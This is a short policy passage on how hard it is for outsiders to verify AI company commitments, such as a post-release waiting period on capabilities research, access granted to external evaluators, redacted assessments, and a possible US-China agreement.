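A waiting period is hard for outsiders to check, though it seems simpler because it only requires a company not to use a new model for capabilities research. The company keeps the records of that use, and an outsider can't tell whether they are complete. People would also have to agree on what counts as capabilities research. If a model repaired a fault in the company's data-processing code during the 14 days, the company might or might not have broken the rule.

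Evaluators inside a company can see much more. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture access similar to an employee's. But the public still learns only what the evaluators are allowed to publish. Anthropic redacted forecasts for future models from METR's assessment of the company's acceleration. It based its November declaration on that kind of evidence, so readers cannot check the basis for the declaration.

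An international agreement would be even harder to verify, because neither the United States nor China would have much reason to trust evaluators chosen by the other side's companies. Each country would need evidence it could check itself, and would have to provide the same kind of evidence about its own companies without revealing how to build their models.
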